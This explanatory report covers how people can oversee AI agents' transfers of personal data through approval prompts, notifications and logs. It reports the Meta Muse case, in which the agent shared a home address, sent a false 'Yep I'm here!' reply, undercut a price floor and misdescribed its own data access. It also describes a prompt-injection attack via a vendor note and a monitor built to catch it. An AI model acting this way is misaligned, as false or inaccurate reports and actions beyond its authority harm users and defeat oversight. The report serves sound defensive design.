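# Alerts and Logs for Overseeing Data Sharing Between AI Agents

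## How AI agents pass on personal data, and where a person can watch

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions for a person, such as sending messages, calling online services, filling in forms and buying things. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a prompt, an agent runs the model in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next, and it can continue for hours without the person watching. Most of these actions share information about the person. A restaurant asks for a name and a time, an airline for a passport number, and a clinic for a reason for the visit. The agent passes these details to companies, strangers and other agents.

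A *transfer* occurs when an agent passes data to another agent, a service or a person outside the user's control. Users can oversee transfers through alerts and logs. An *alert* draws the user's attention to a transfer that is about to happen or has just happened. An alert that comes before the transfer and requires a yes or no is an *approval prompt*; one that informs the user and needs no answer is a *notification*. A *transfer log* is a lasting record that the user can read later. Banks have long used all three: customers confirm payments in an app, get a text message a minute after a card purchase, and receive a monthly statement listing everything. But bank customers already know about most of those payments because they made them. An agent chooses its own transfers, many of them while the user is asleep or at work, so the user may not know there is anything to check.

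### How the data travels

The simplest way for an AI agent to pass on personal data is a tool call. A language model only produces text, so the program that runs it carries out the actions. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and fields to fill in. When the model outputs a request to search for flights, with dates and airports filled in, the program sends the request to the flight service and adds the answer to the model's input for the next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives tools and data sources a common format for this, so that one agent can use a mailbox, a calendar and a booking site without special code for each. The agent shares personal data through what the model writes in the fields. Some fields accept only a date, but a free-text field, such as a note to the hotel, can contain a medical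 diagnosis as well as a request for a quiet room.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025, connects an agent to another agent rather than to a tool. As Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) explain in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, each agent has an AgentCard, a machine-readable description that other agents use to find it and work with it. The two agents prove their identity to each other with signed digital tokens, and the user's agent then sends a message that opens a task, such as finding a room for three nights. The other agent returns a result, but it can first pause the task to ask for more information. The user's agent may start by sharing only dates and, a few exchanges later, be asked about age, nationality or health, so nobody can list in advance which data the task will share.

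Companies can also link their agents in a chain. A hotel's agent may pass a guest's details to a payment company's agent, which may call a fraud-checking service at another firm. The guest's agent takes part only in the transfer to the hotel, so any record it keeps covers only that transfer.

Louck and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a user who asks an agent to book flights, a hotel and a taxi for a holiday, and gives it access to a calendar and a means of payment. The agent reads the whole calendar, including medical appointments, and gives the booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days, long enough for further charges. In the July 2025 version of the protocol, the researchers found no mechanism for notifying users that agents were sharing sensitive data or for asking their consent, and they propose adding one. Without one, alerts can come only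 from the product built around the protocol, so what users are told depends on the company whose agent they use.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a traveller's assistant books a trip by exchanging data with the agents of an airline, a hotel and an insurer. It makes 60 transfers a day, an invented figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Most contain travel dates, a price limit, a seat preference or the number of guests. A few contain more sensitive data, such as a passport number for the airline, payment details for the hotel or an answer about the traveller's health for the insurer.

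One of the few, the health answer, passes through the following stages.

1. *Set-up.* Weeks before the trip, the traveller connects a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card to the assistant and answers its permission questions. An answer such as "always" becomes a *standing rule*, a decision in advance about a whole kind of transfer. The traveller has a say here, but over transfers that do not exist yet.
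2. *The question.* The assistant sends the insurer's agent the dates and the destination and requests a quote. The insurer's agent replies with a question: has the traveller had treatment for a heart condition in the past two years?
3. *The draft.* The assistant finds a letter from a cardiology clinic in the mailbox and composes a reply that gives the diagnosis, the medicine and the name of the clinic. A plain "yes" would have done. For a moment this reply exists only on the traveller's side, with its recipient and its exact wording already fixed. An approval prompt can show both to the traveller now. A separate program, often a second AI model, can also check the reply at this point and let it through, block it or refer it to the traveller; this is *automated screening*.
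4. *The sending.* The reply leaves. From here on the traveller's own software can send a notification and write an entry in the log, and it can do nothing to bring the data back.
5. *The onward journey.* The insurer's agent may forward the answer to an underwriter or to a company that scores medical risk. The traveller's assistant sees none of this. If a record exists, the insurer holds it.
6. *The result.* A quote comes back and the traveller accepts it. The log may get its first reader now, or months later in a dispute over a claim, or never.

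An agent normally sends a message a fraction of a second after drafting it. An approval prompt holds the message until a person answers, which gives the traveller their only chance to see the diagnosis and the clinic's name before the insurer does.

### A keyboard, an address and "Allow Always"

A case from September 2026 shows how a person can pass through all of these stages without noticing. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud and connects to a person's email, calendar and apps. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes several safeguards similar to the tools above. A separate program called Sentinel must give approval before anything Muse does reaches the internet, and it asks the person when necessary. Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows a "complete audit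 trail" of what it has done and plans to do. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a launch-day post by a Meta engineer, adds that the agent cannot override Sentinel. Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers may try to steer it through the data it reads.

Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address* describes screenshots of a listing for a $15 Logitech keyboard and a conversation in which Muse arranges a pickup and the buyer receives Robb's address. The buyer wrote that he would try to come that night between 8 and 10 and would message first.

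*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and messaged repeatedly. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name, offering to try again another day, and Robb received a report only after that. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the report's opening, "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup", and Robb's answer, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me."

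Robb and Meta at first disagreed about whether Muse had asked his permission. David Singleton, of the Muse team, wrote that in earlier reports of this kind Muse had turned out to be following instructions and to have asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that he had heard nothing about this sale until the buyer was already at his building. The records largely reconcile the two accounts. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech article on the case, Robb went through them with Meta's team and found that during set-up Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to message Marketplace buyers. He had pressed "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had typed in himself. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta concluded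 that Muse had not broken the privacy settings in force, and by Robb's account promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

Robb gave permission once, for messages in general, before there was a buyer or a deal. That permission covered both "yes, it's still available" and his home address, because it applied to the channel regardless of content. If Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it let the address through, most likely because of the standing permission, though this is an inference. The reply at 9:27 matters as much as the address. It was false, but a true reply would also have been a disclosure, since it would have told a stranger whether anyone was at home.

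The permission does not explain everything Muse did. According to the Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse suggested to a buyer on another of Robb's listings that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this as an error when the AP asked. Much of the story rests on Robb's own posts and screenshots. It ended fairly well, since he lives in a building with security and the buyer later came back and bought something else from him.

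The mistake probably came to light partly because the recipient was a person, not another agent. He stood at the door, sent messages, lost his temper and left a bad rating. An insurer's agent that receives a diagnosis when a "yes" would have been enough has no reason to complain, and the quote still arrives.

### What a prompt, a notification and a log can each do

The approval prompt is the only one of these tools that can stop a transfer. Had Muse shown Robb the message with his address in it and waited, he could have refused the price or the pickup, or withheld the address until he was home. But the agent has to wait for his answer. In the trip example, a prompt for each of the 60 transfers would mean one every 16 minutes of a 16-hour waking day, and any that came up at three in the morning would wait until the person woke, by which time the room might be gone. A prompt also works only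 if the person reads it and recognises a bad transfer on sight. Most prompts also include an option to skip later ones, as when "Allow Always" turned one answer into a rule for every message that followed.

A notification is less work for the user and does not hold up the agent, but it comes too late to keep anything secret. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the AP that a user can withdraw an agent's access later but that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. This applies even more to data that another company's agent has received. A notification can still limit the consequences if it comes soon enough. A notice when the address went out would have let Robb call off the pickup. Even one at 9:15 would have given him 12 minutes to write to the buyer before the false reply went out, and 23 before the man left. The notification he actually got was a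 report late that night, when he could do little except apologise.

A transfer log doesn't block transfers or interrupt anyone, so it can record all 60 of the day's transfers, including those too minor for an alert. People can use it later to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time, such as which companies have the passport number, or what the insurer learned and when. Robb used the log to trace the address back to a permission and a template, which neither he nor Meta could do from memory. But he opened it only because something had already gone wrong, and a log can't protect anyone if nobody reads it.

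The log also has to record the actual traffic, because the agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute. In a separate dispute that month, the journalist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had obtained the content of his private messages without his permission. When he asked the agent how, it answered that it was syncing the notifications on his device. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta denied the access could have happened and that Singleton called the agent's explanation inaccurate. So even by Meta's account, Muse misdescribed its conduct to its user. A language model asked about its past actions produces plausible text that may not match what happened.

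People can combine alerts and logs, as some older software does. Little Snitch, a firewall for Mac computers, monitors apps' internet connections. In its alert mode, according to Starry Hope's *Little Snitch 7 Beta and Its Research Assistant*, it holds each new connection until the user allows or denies it, then saves the answer as a rule so that it doesn't ask again. In its silent mode, it allows every connection and keeps a record. The set-up screen recommends silent mode to new users, and the maker suggests recording for a few days before switching to alerts, so that users are asked only about connections that no rule covers. Users can consult the record as they write rules and see what each rule would allow. Robb had no transfers to look at when he wrote his rules. This approach is riskier for AI agents, because a few days of unchecked connections from a Mac are usually harmless, while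 an agent that spends its first few days recording in silence may give out a home address on the first day.

All of these tools report to the user, but the data often includes other people. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, pointed out to the AP that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to this. In the trip example, the passport number of anyone travelling with the user goes to the airline in the same message, while the assistant's prompts, notifications and log all go to the person who made the booking.

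## Deciding which transfers are high-risk

The travel assistant makes 60 transfers a day, and few people have the patience to look at more than a handful, so alerts help only if they pick out the right ones. A *high-risk transfer* is one that could do the user or other people serious or irreversible harm if it is wrong, for example because it contains the wrong data or goes to the wrong recipient. Sending a passport number to an airline is high-risk even though agents usually do it correctly, because a mistake could do serious harm.

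Five features of a transfer help to estimate that cost:

- *The kind of data.* A diagnosis, a password or a passport number can do more damage in the wrong hands than a seat preference.
- *The recipient.* An airline that the traveller has chosen is a safer recipient than a stranger on Facebook Marketplace, or than a company whose agent passes data on to others.
- *The purpose.* An insurer needs some health information to price a policy and none to send a newsletter.
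- *Reversibility.* The data will not come back, so what counts is whether the user can undo the consequences. A bank can replace a card number within days, but a diagnosis stays with a person for life.
- *Other people.* A message may include a companion's passport number or a friend's news, and neither of them chose the agent.

The kind of data is the easiest of these for a program to check, because card and passport numbers have recognisable formats. But if alerts depend only on a list of sensitive data types, they can miss revealing messages. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, his home address would probably be on such a list, but the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" would not, and such a reply can be just as revealing.

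### Judging a transfer by its setting

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, judges how data moves as well as the data itself. People often tell doctors, banks and friends intimate things, but they object when the information then moves in a way that breaks the expectations under which they gave it. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises the theory, five parameters describe any flow of information: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the data passes, such as "in confidence" or "only with consent". A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of its setting.

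The traveller's passport number is among their most sensitive data, but the assistant can appropriately send it to the airline because airlines routinely ask for it on international flights and travellers expect to give it. If the number belongs to a companion, the transfer is appropriate only if the companion agreed to it.

The insurer is a proper recipient of the health answer and requested it for a proper reason. But the transfer breaks the norm because the assistant sent far more information than the "yes" that the question called for.

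Suppose the assistant also tells the hotel that the traveller has a heart condition and would like a quiet room. The hotel can use the request but not the reason. A list that marked all health data as sensitive would treat this message, the overlong answer to the insurer and a plain "yes" to the insurer in the same way, although the traveller would expect the assistant to send only the "yes".

European data protection law has a related rule, purpose limitation, which requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts later uses that are incompatible with them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which focuses on AI systems with lasting memory, argues that this rule covers only part of the problem because a legal purpose does not correspond exactly to recipients, types of information and transmission principles. A user who shares medical details to get health advice accepts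 their use for that advice, but a system that retrieves whatever seems relevant can bring them up in another setting. The travel assistant did something similar when it found the clinic's letter in the mailbox.

Language models often misjudge what they may share in a given setting. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had two models play people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders shared information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who had no right to it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary applications on a screen, traces leaks to messages that include more than the task warrants. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists this as one of three common patterns. The second is sending a message to too wide an audience, for instance through a calendar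 description or a group thread. In the third, the agent leaves out the sensitive fact but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel to book a taxi to a cardiology clinic without mentioning a heart condition, and a filter that searches outgoing messages for medical terms could easily let the request through.

The three verdicts on the trip were easy to reach because airlines, insurers and hotels have settled customs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work in many contexts at once and help shape their norms, so the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. Some argue that the theory must be abandoned because there is not yet a space with well-defined norms to reason from. That seems too strong for a travel booking, where the insurer's agent still acts for an insurer. The argument is stronger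 for exchanges with no human precedent, such as one assistant asking another for its user's whole calendar to coordinate better.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

A person can judge the note to the hotel by reading it, but some transfers look harmless to anyone who reads them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may use the sending tool, and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw invoice data that the user ruled out.

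The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a message to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the action itself.

To catch cumulative violations, the researchers built a monitor that traces where a file's contents came from. It records the calls that the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of them. From this record it builds a graph that links each file to the files behind it. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading sources z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

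L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of everything z descends from. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a source without using it. Ancestry alone cannot decide the invoice case, because a genuine total also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore compares the user's restriction with the steps that produced the file. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record has a gap, "unknown".

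In the study that tested approval screens with 80 people, the researchers also ran the monitor on 120 checkpoints where an action would break the user's policy and 120 matching harmless ones. The monitor caught 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, and raised five false alerts on the harmless checkpoints. The 120 violations are five scripted variants each of 24 attacks, so they are less varied than 120 separate attacks would be.

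The researchers removed parts of the monitor to measure how much each one contributes. Without the links between files, it caught 60.0% of cumulative violations, and without its memory of earlier steps, only 20.0%. Without the user's instructions to compare against, it caught 37.5%, and false alerts rose from five to 15 in 120. General warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for knowing what the user forbade. The monitor also depends on a complete record, and detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8% when the researchers withheld part of it.

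With a full record, the monitor was good at stopping forbidden actions. In 120 attack runs for each of two small open models, it cut the number of runs with forbidden actions from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs when the monitor could block actions.

A personal assistant would probably be harder to monitor, though the study did not test one. The agents in the experiment took at most 15 actions per task, whereas an assistant might keep a single file of notes for months. It will eventually write in that file after reading the clinic's letter, and under the cautious rule, everything it later writes from those notes counts as derived from the letter too. The graph also ends where the data leaves the user's side, so it cannot show what the hotel's agent combines a file with.

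Recipients can also combine pieces of information that are harmless on their own. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) constructs scenarios in which no single agent can see a sensitive fact, but an adversary who questions several agents can derive it. For example, an airline may know that a passenger asked for a wheelchair, and a hotel may know that the same person needs a fridge for medicine. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes this kind of combination as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

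Leaks may be more common early in a conversation between agents than later. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs of agents working together and counted 311 first-time disclosures of protected information. Of these, 188 came in turns 1 to 3 and 69 in turns 11 to 20. The count covers individual secrets, so harmless pieces of information could still add up to a leak. But it suggests that the opening messages to an unfamiliar agent deserve the closest attention.

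### Sorting tools by consequence

A monitor like this one needs a restriction to enforce, but most users will not write one for every task. They are more likely to set standing rules for broad kinds of action, such as "never send health data". To apply such a rule, a program has to know which of the agent's tools the rule covers, and tools often have technical names that don't make their function clear.

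*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests whether a language model can do this sorting, and also reports an experiment with 113 people. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The model used each tool's name, description and input fields to label it on three dimensions. Action type is what the tool can do, such as read, send, delete or spend. Data sensitivity is whether it handles health, financial, location, identity or personal-communication data. Externality is whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Action and data need separate labels because a tool that reads bank records handles sensitive data even though reading is a harmless action.

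Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, which Yan chose to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model agreed with people on the main action for 90.0% of the test tools, on externality for 86.9% and on data sensitivity for 77.8%. The people agreed closely with one another about sensitivity, so vague categories do not explain the lower score. A likelier reason is that a tool's description seldom reveals what data will pass through it, since a tool that opens files, for example, could open a recipe or a medical record.

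The model is therefore weakest on the dimension that matters most for transfers of personal data. Its labels also apply to the tool rather than to each use of it, much as Robb's "Allow Always" covered every Marketplace message regardless of content.

If the model labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the rule never applies and the data leaves without anyone noticing. If it labels a harmless tool as dangerous, the user gets a needless prompt or the agent fails at a task it could have done. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action and found that the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If three of the assistant's 60 daily transfers are high-risk and errors are spread evenly across all transfers, the traveller would see about two needless stops a day, and one dangerous transfer would go through every two or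 three days.

The program stores each label and reuses it, so in practice a dangerous tool with the wrong label would get through every time. Referring doubtful cases to the user helped only a little, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. Referral cut misses from 14% to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The tests did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

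### Where people draw the line

Even if a system could sort transfers perfectly, someone would still have to decide which kinds call for caution. One approach is to ask people what they would share and turn their answers into a default list.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person considered 20 requests and chose whether to always share each piece of data, share it once, refuse once or never share it. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests, 36.0% in travel and 22.2% in finance. Within travel, they chose "always" for 43.9% of the data that the calendar tool requested, but for only 17.8% with the cloud drive, where the assistant would look for passport scans and visa records.

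The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the answers (share or refuse), which is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if opinion splits evenly. Music listening history scored 0.125 and travel destination 0.259, so nearly everyone gave the same answer about each. Travel itinerary scored 0.486 and passport documents 0.485, a split of roughly 60 to 40. A destination and an itinerary can describe the same trip, but the itinerary's added detail divided people.

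People's willingness to share data is also a poor guide to whether a task needs it. The researchers deliberately included unnecessary data in a quarter of the requests. When participants mistook this data for necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A default list based on what people accept would therefore let through a lot of unnecessary data.

People disagree more about messages that break ordinary privacy norms. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, showed 169 people scenarios of this kind from a pool of 60, such as a man telling a friend about another friend's family crisis. Participants judged nine versions of each message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. Two people who judged the same scenario from the same position agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with about 50% expected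 by chance. Each person's judgments also varied between scenarios, so a single privacy setting would fit few people well.

When participants imagined an AI agent sending the message, they objected more to names and other identifiers, though they were no less willing to share overall. Among people sharing their own information, acceptance of a brief message that named them fell by about 24 percentage points. Rules that people set for their own messages may therefore be too loose for their agents.

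In 40 of the 60 scenarios, the information was about someone other than the sender. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent's user should not have sole authority over other people's data, but they do not specify how an agent should settle a conflict between the parties.

A system could instead learn each person's preferences. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, tested this on answers from the same 169 people, so the results do not independently confirm the disagreement. Acceptance ranged from 73.76% for brief, anonymous messages to 29.21% for detailed ones that named the person. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.4, predicted 72.45% of judgments correctly after seeing a person's answers to six other scenarios, and 61.87% without them. In 68% of cases, its prediction was closer to the person's real answer than the average of other participants' answers was, although that average came from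 only a few people per scenario.

Wu and colleagues predicted people's answers with 85.1% accuracy by combining each person's earlier answers with those of similar people. They tested only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases in which people wanted to be asked again. Accepting only the most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but the model could then decide only about a quarter of requests.

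A general profile predicts a person's privacy choices much less well than their past decisions do. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, gave nine models the backgrounds, experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including Wu and colleagues'. The best model predicted 40.4% of their answers correctly. This is better than guessing, since most questions had four or five possible answers, but far from good enough to decide for someone. Asking users a few privacy questions at set-up therefore cannot replace a record of their real choices.

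A default list can therefore settle the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as giving a film service someone's favourite genres. For itineraries and passport documents, any single setting would be wrong for about four people in ten. But a person's willingness to share data doesn't make sharing it less risky. A traveller who is happy to give any airline a passport number loses as much as a cautious one if the number goes to a fraudster's agent. So designers can mark transfers as high-risk by the same criteria of harm for everyone, and let users choose which ordinary transfers they also want to hear about. A companion's passport number should stay in the high-risk group whatever the user prefers, since the companion had no say in the settings.

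## Choosing whether to block, ask, notify or only record

Once a program has estimated the risk of a transfer, it can block the transfer, hold it and ask the user, let it through and notify the user, or let it through and only record it. The program should log every transfer, whichever option it uses. An alert is worth sending if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and attention it takes from the user.

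### What an alert is worth

Let p be the chance that a transfer is harmful and L the loss if it is. Let h be the chance that the user catches the problem on seeing an alert, and r the share of the loss that the user can still avert after the data has left. Then:

value of asking = p × h × L − cost of asking

value of notifying = p × h × r × L − cost of notifying

If a transfer is harmful and the user notices, an approval prompt prevents the whole loss, while a notification reduces it only by the share r.

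Suppose a harmful transfer would cost the traveller $2,000, the traveller catches half of the harmful transfers that an alert shows, and a fifth of the loss is still avertable afterwards. Suppose also that a prompt costs $0.50 of the traveller's time and a notification $0.10. All of these figures are invented for illustration. The values compared with only recording the transfer are:

| Chance of harm | Ask | Notify | Only record |
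|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 − $0.50 = $9.50 | $2.00 − $0.10 = $1.90 | $0 |
| 0.01% | $0.10 − $0.50 = −$0.40 | $0.02 − $0.10 = −$0.08 | $0 |

At 1%, asking is clearly best. At 0.01%, either alert costs more than it saves, so it is better only to record. If three of the assistant's 60 daily transfers are at 1% and the other 57 are at 0.01%, prompts for the three are worth $28.50 a day. Prompts for all 60 are worth only $5.70, because the other 57 waste $22.80. Even the $5.70 assumes that the traveller reads the sixtieth prompt as carefully as the first, and attention falls as alerts repeat.

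With these figures, asking breaks even when one transfer in 2,000 is harmful, so the program only needs to judge whether p is above or below this threshold. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $200,000 justifies a prompt as much as a 1% chance of losing $2,000, since the expected loss is $20 in both cases. L should also include losses to other people, such as a companion whose passport number is in the message.

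Notifying is never the best choice in this example. Like asking, it breaks even at one in 2,000, and above that asking does better. If the user catches problems equally often either way, notifying can be the best choice only when the ratio of its cost to the cost of asking is less than r, and here both are 0.2.

The harm from leaking a payment card number is easier to undo, because the bank can replace the card and refund fraudulent charges. If r is 0.8 and the other figures stay the same, notifying is best when between one in 8,000 and one in 500 transfers are harmful. At one in 1,000, notifying is worth $0.70, compared with $0.50 for asking. Notifications therefore suit moderately risky transfers whose consequences the user can largely undo.

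### The cost of waiting

The $0.50 covers only the traveller's time, but a prompt can also delay the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that share one person's limited attention, assigns separate penalties to the interruption, the time the person spends answering and each period in which a task remains unfinished. If an agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, only the interruption penalty applies. The model also lets an agent search for information, which has its own penalty but can be better than asking. The travel assistant might reread the insurer's question and see that a "yes" is enough, so no prompt is needed.

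A delay in answering a prompt can change which option is best. Suppose a prompt arrives at three in the morning and the hotel raises its price by $15 before the traveller wakes. If the chance of harm is 1%, asking loses $5.50, while notifying is still worth $1.90.

The assistant can avoid much of this delay by holding only the steps that depend on the answer. The program lists what each remaining step needs, holds every step that uses the pending answer, directly or through another step, and lets the rest continue. While the health answer is waiting for approval, the insurer cannot give a quote and the assistant cannot buy the policy, but it can still compare flights, reserve a room and choose seats. If the traveller takes eight hours to respond, only the insurance is delayed.

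*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes something similar for agreements between agents. An agent can accept some clauses of another agent's terms of use and dispute others. The other agent must then refuse only the services that the disputed clauses govern, because refusing every service could make later steps in a long task fail. The proposal concerns terms of use, so applying it to a user's pending approval is an inference.

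Some dependencies are easy to miss. Booking a non-refundable flight does not require answering a health question, but a traveller with a heart condition may not want the flight without insurance. The program should hold steps like this too, because the traveller cannot undo the booking if they refuse to share the diagnosis and the insurer then declines to cover them. The program also needs a rule for unanswered prompts. Treating them as refusals is safer, since the assistant can ask again the next day.

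Prompts in the middle of a task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp (2025) modelled the time people spend confirming an agent's work, finding and correcting its mistakes, and redoing the steps that followed, then used the model to decide when the agent should stop for a check. In an experiment where 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model minimises time on the assumption that people can fix errors by redoing steps. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so for data transfers the check has to come before the risky step, even when a later one would be faster.

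### When to block without asking

Blocking does not depend on the user's attention, so it prevents the whole expected loss, p × L. But it also stops harmless transfers, and the user loses whatever those would have achieved. Call that benefit B. If the user would have approved every harmless transfer, blocking is better than asking when:

p × (1 − h) × L > (1 − p) × B − cost of asking

The left side is the harm that the user would fail to stop, and the right side is the benefit lost by blocking, minus the burden of the prompt that blocking avoids.

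With the same figures and a 1% chance of harm, the left side is $10, so the program should block a transfer whose benefit is below about $10.60 and ask about one whose benefit is higher. Telling the hotel about the heart condition adds almost no benefit to the request for a quiet room, so the program should block that message. The trip can't happen unless the airline gets the passport number, so the benefit of sending it is the value of the whole trip, and the program should ask. If the chance of harm is 20%, blocking is better than asking for any benefit up to about $250.

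Blocking a message often loses less of the benefit than it seems to, because the agent can redraft the message. When the program blocks the overlong reply to the insurer, the assistant can send "yes" instead, and the traveller still gets the quote without seeing a prompt.

Blocking is also better when the user has little chance of spotting the problem. The supplier invoices were hidden behind an ordinary file name, so h was close to zero for anyone who saw only that name and the recipient, and asking them would have been of almost no use.

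The user's approval is also not enough for a companion's passport number, which the assistant should hold until the companion agrees.

### What the user can still undo

The value of a notification depends on r, which in turn depends on what the user can do after receiving it. The quickest remedy is usually to revoke the agent's tokens, the digital credentials that let it read data or take actions on a service, but this only stops further access.

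Revocation also takes time to work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares several designs. A service can check each token against a central list before accepting it, which adds a network request to every transaction. Tokens can instead expire after about five minutes, so a revoked agent fails the next time it tries to renew one. A third option links each token to the one it came from and has the service check the whole chain. The user can then cut off a single branch, but the check takes longer as the chain grows.

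Stopping a chain of agents is harder. Under A2A, an agent can ask another to cancel a task, but *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns that "success is not guaranteed", since the task may have finished or reached a stage at which the other agent cannot cancel it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why even a successful cancellation does not prove that all work has stopped. In their example, a task leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with a provider. The user's software receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local program has exited, but a remote worker can still act on the reservation because the queue has already accepted the message. In the trip example, the hotel's agent could charge the traveller's card after the assistant had shut down.

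Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for proving that a chain has stopped:

1. A central record marks the user's permission as ended, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each company's system sets up a fence, a point after which it accepts no further action under the old permission.
3. Each system reports, with a digital signature, what it accepted before the fence and which messages it passed to others.
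4. A coordinator matches every message sent with one received, because two companies can each have finished their own work while a message is still travelling between them.

The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or, if evidence is missing, "indeterminate". A company that doesn't reply in time counts as indeterminate, never as stopped. In tests without real companies, late actions already scheduled got through when the software only sent a cancellation or only updated the central record, but the fences stopped them. The procedure needs every company in the chain to cooperate, and anything a company accepted before its fence was in place remains in effect.

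Shutting down the payment company's agent could also interrupt bookings for the hotel's other guests. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the particular delegation the user is withdrawing, so that an agent with another valid authorisation keeps working.

Once data has arrived, the user can only ask the recipient to delete it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, among the laws that apply to AI agents. The regulation lets people request the erasure of their data, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for a legal claim. An insurer that has priced a policy on a diagnosis may well have grounds to keep it. Deletion also does not make an underwriter forget the diagnosis, so r is likely to be small for medical facts.

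### How much leaves before the agent stops

A notification may also lead the user to stop the agent from making more transfers of the same kind. The number that get out in the meantime is:

exposure = rate × delay

Suppose the assistant is contacting many insurers and sends two transfers a minute. The traveller takes 8.5 minutes to see the notification and revoke the token, which remains valid for another five minutes, so 27 transfers leave in 13.5 minutes. If tokens lasted only one minute, 19 transfers would leave in 9.5 minutes. At the assistant's ordinary pace of 60 transfers a day, only about one would leave in half an hour, so the delay matters mainly during bursts.

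Exposure also affects the value of a notification. If the assistant would otherwise have sent the diagnosis to 100 insurers, notifying the traveller of the first transfer can still prevent the last 73. That would avert most of the loss, even though each disclosure is permanent.

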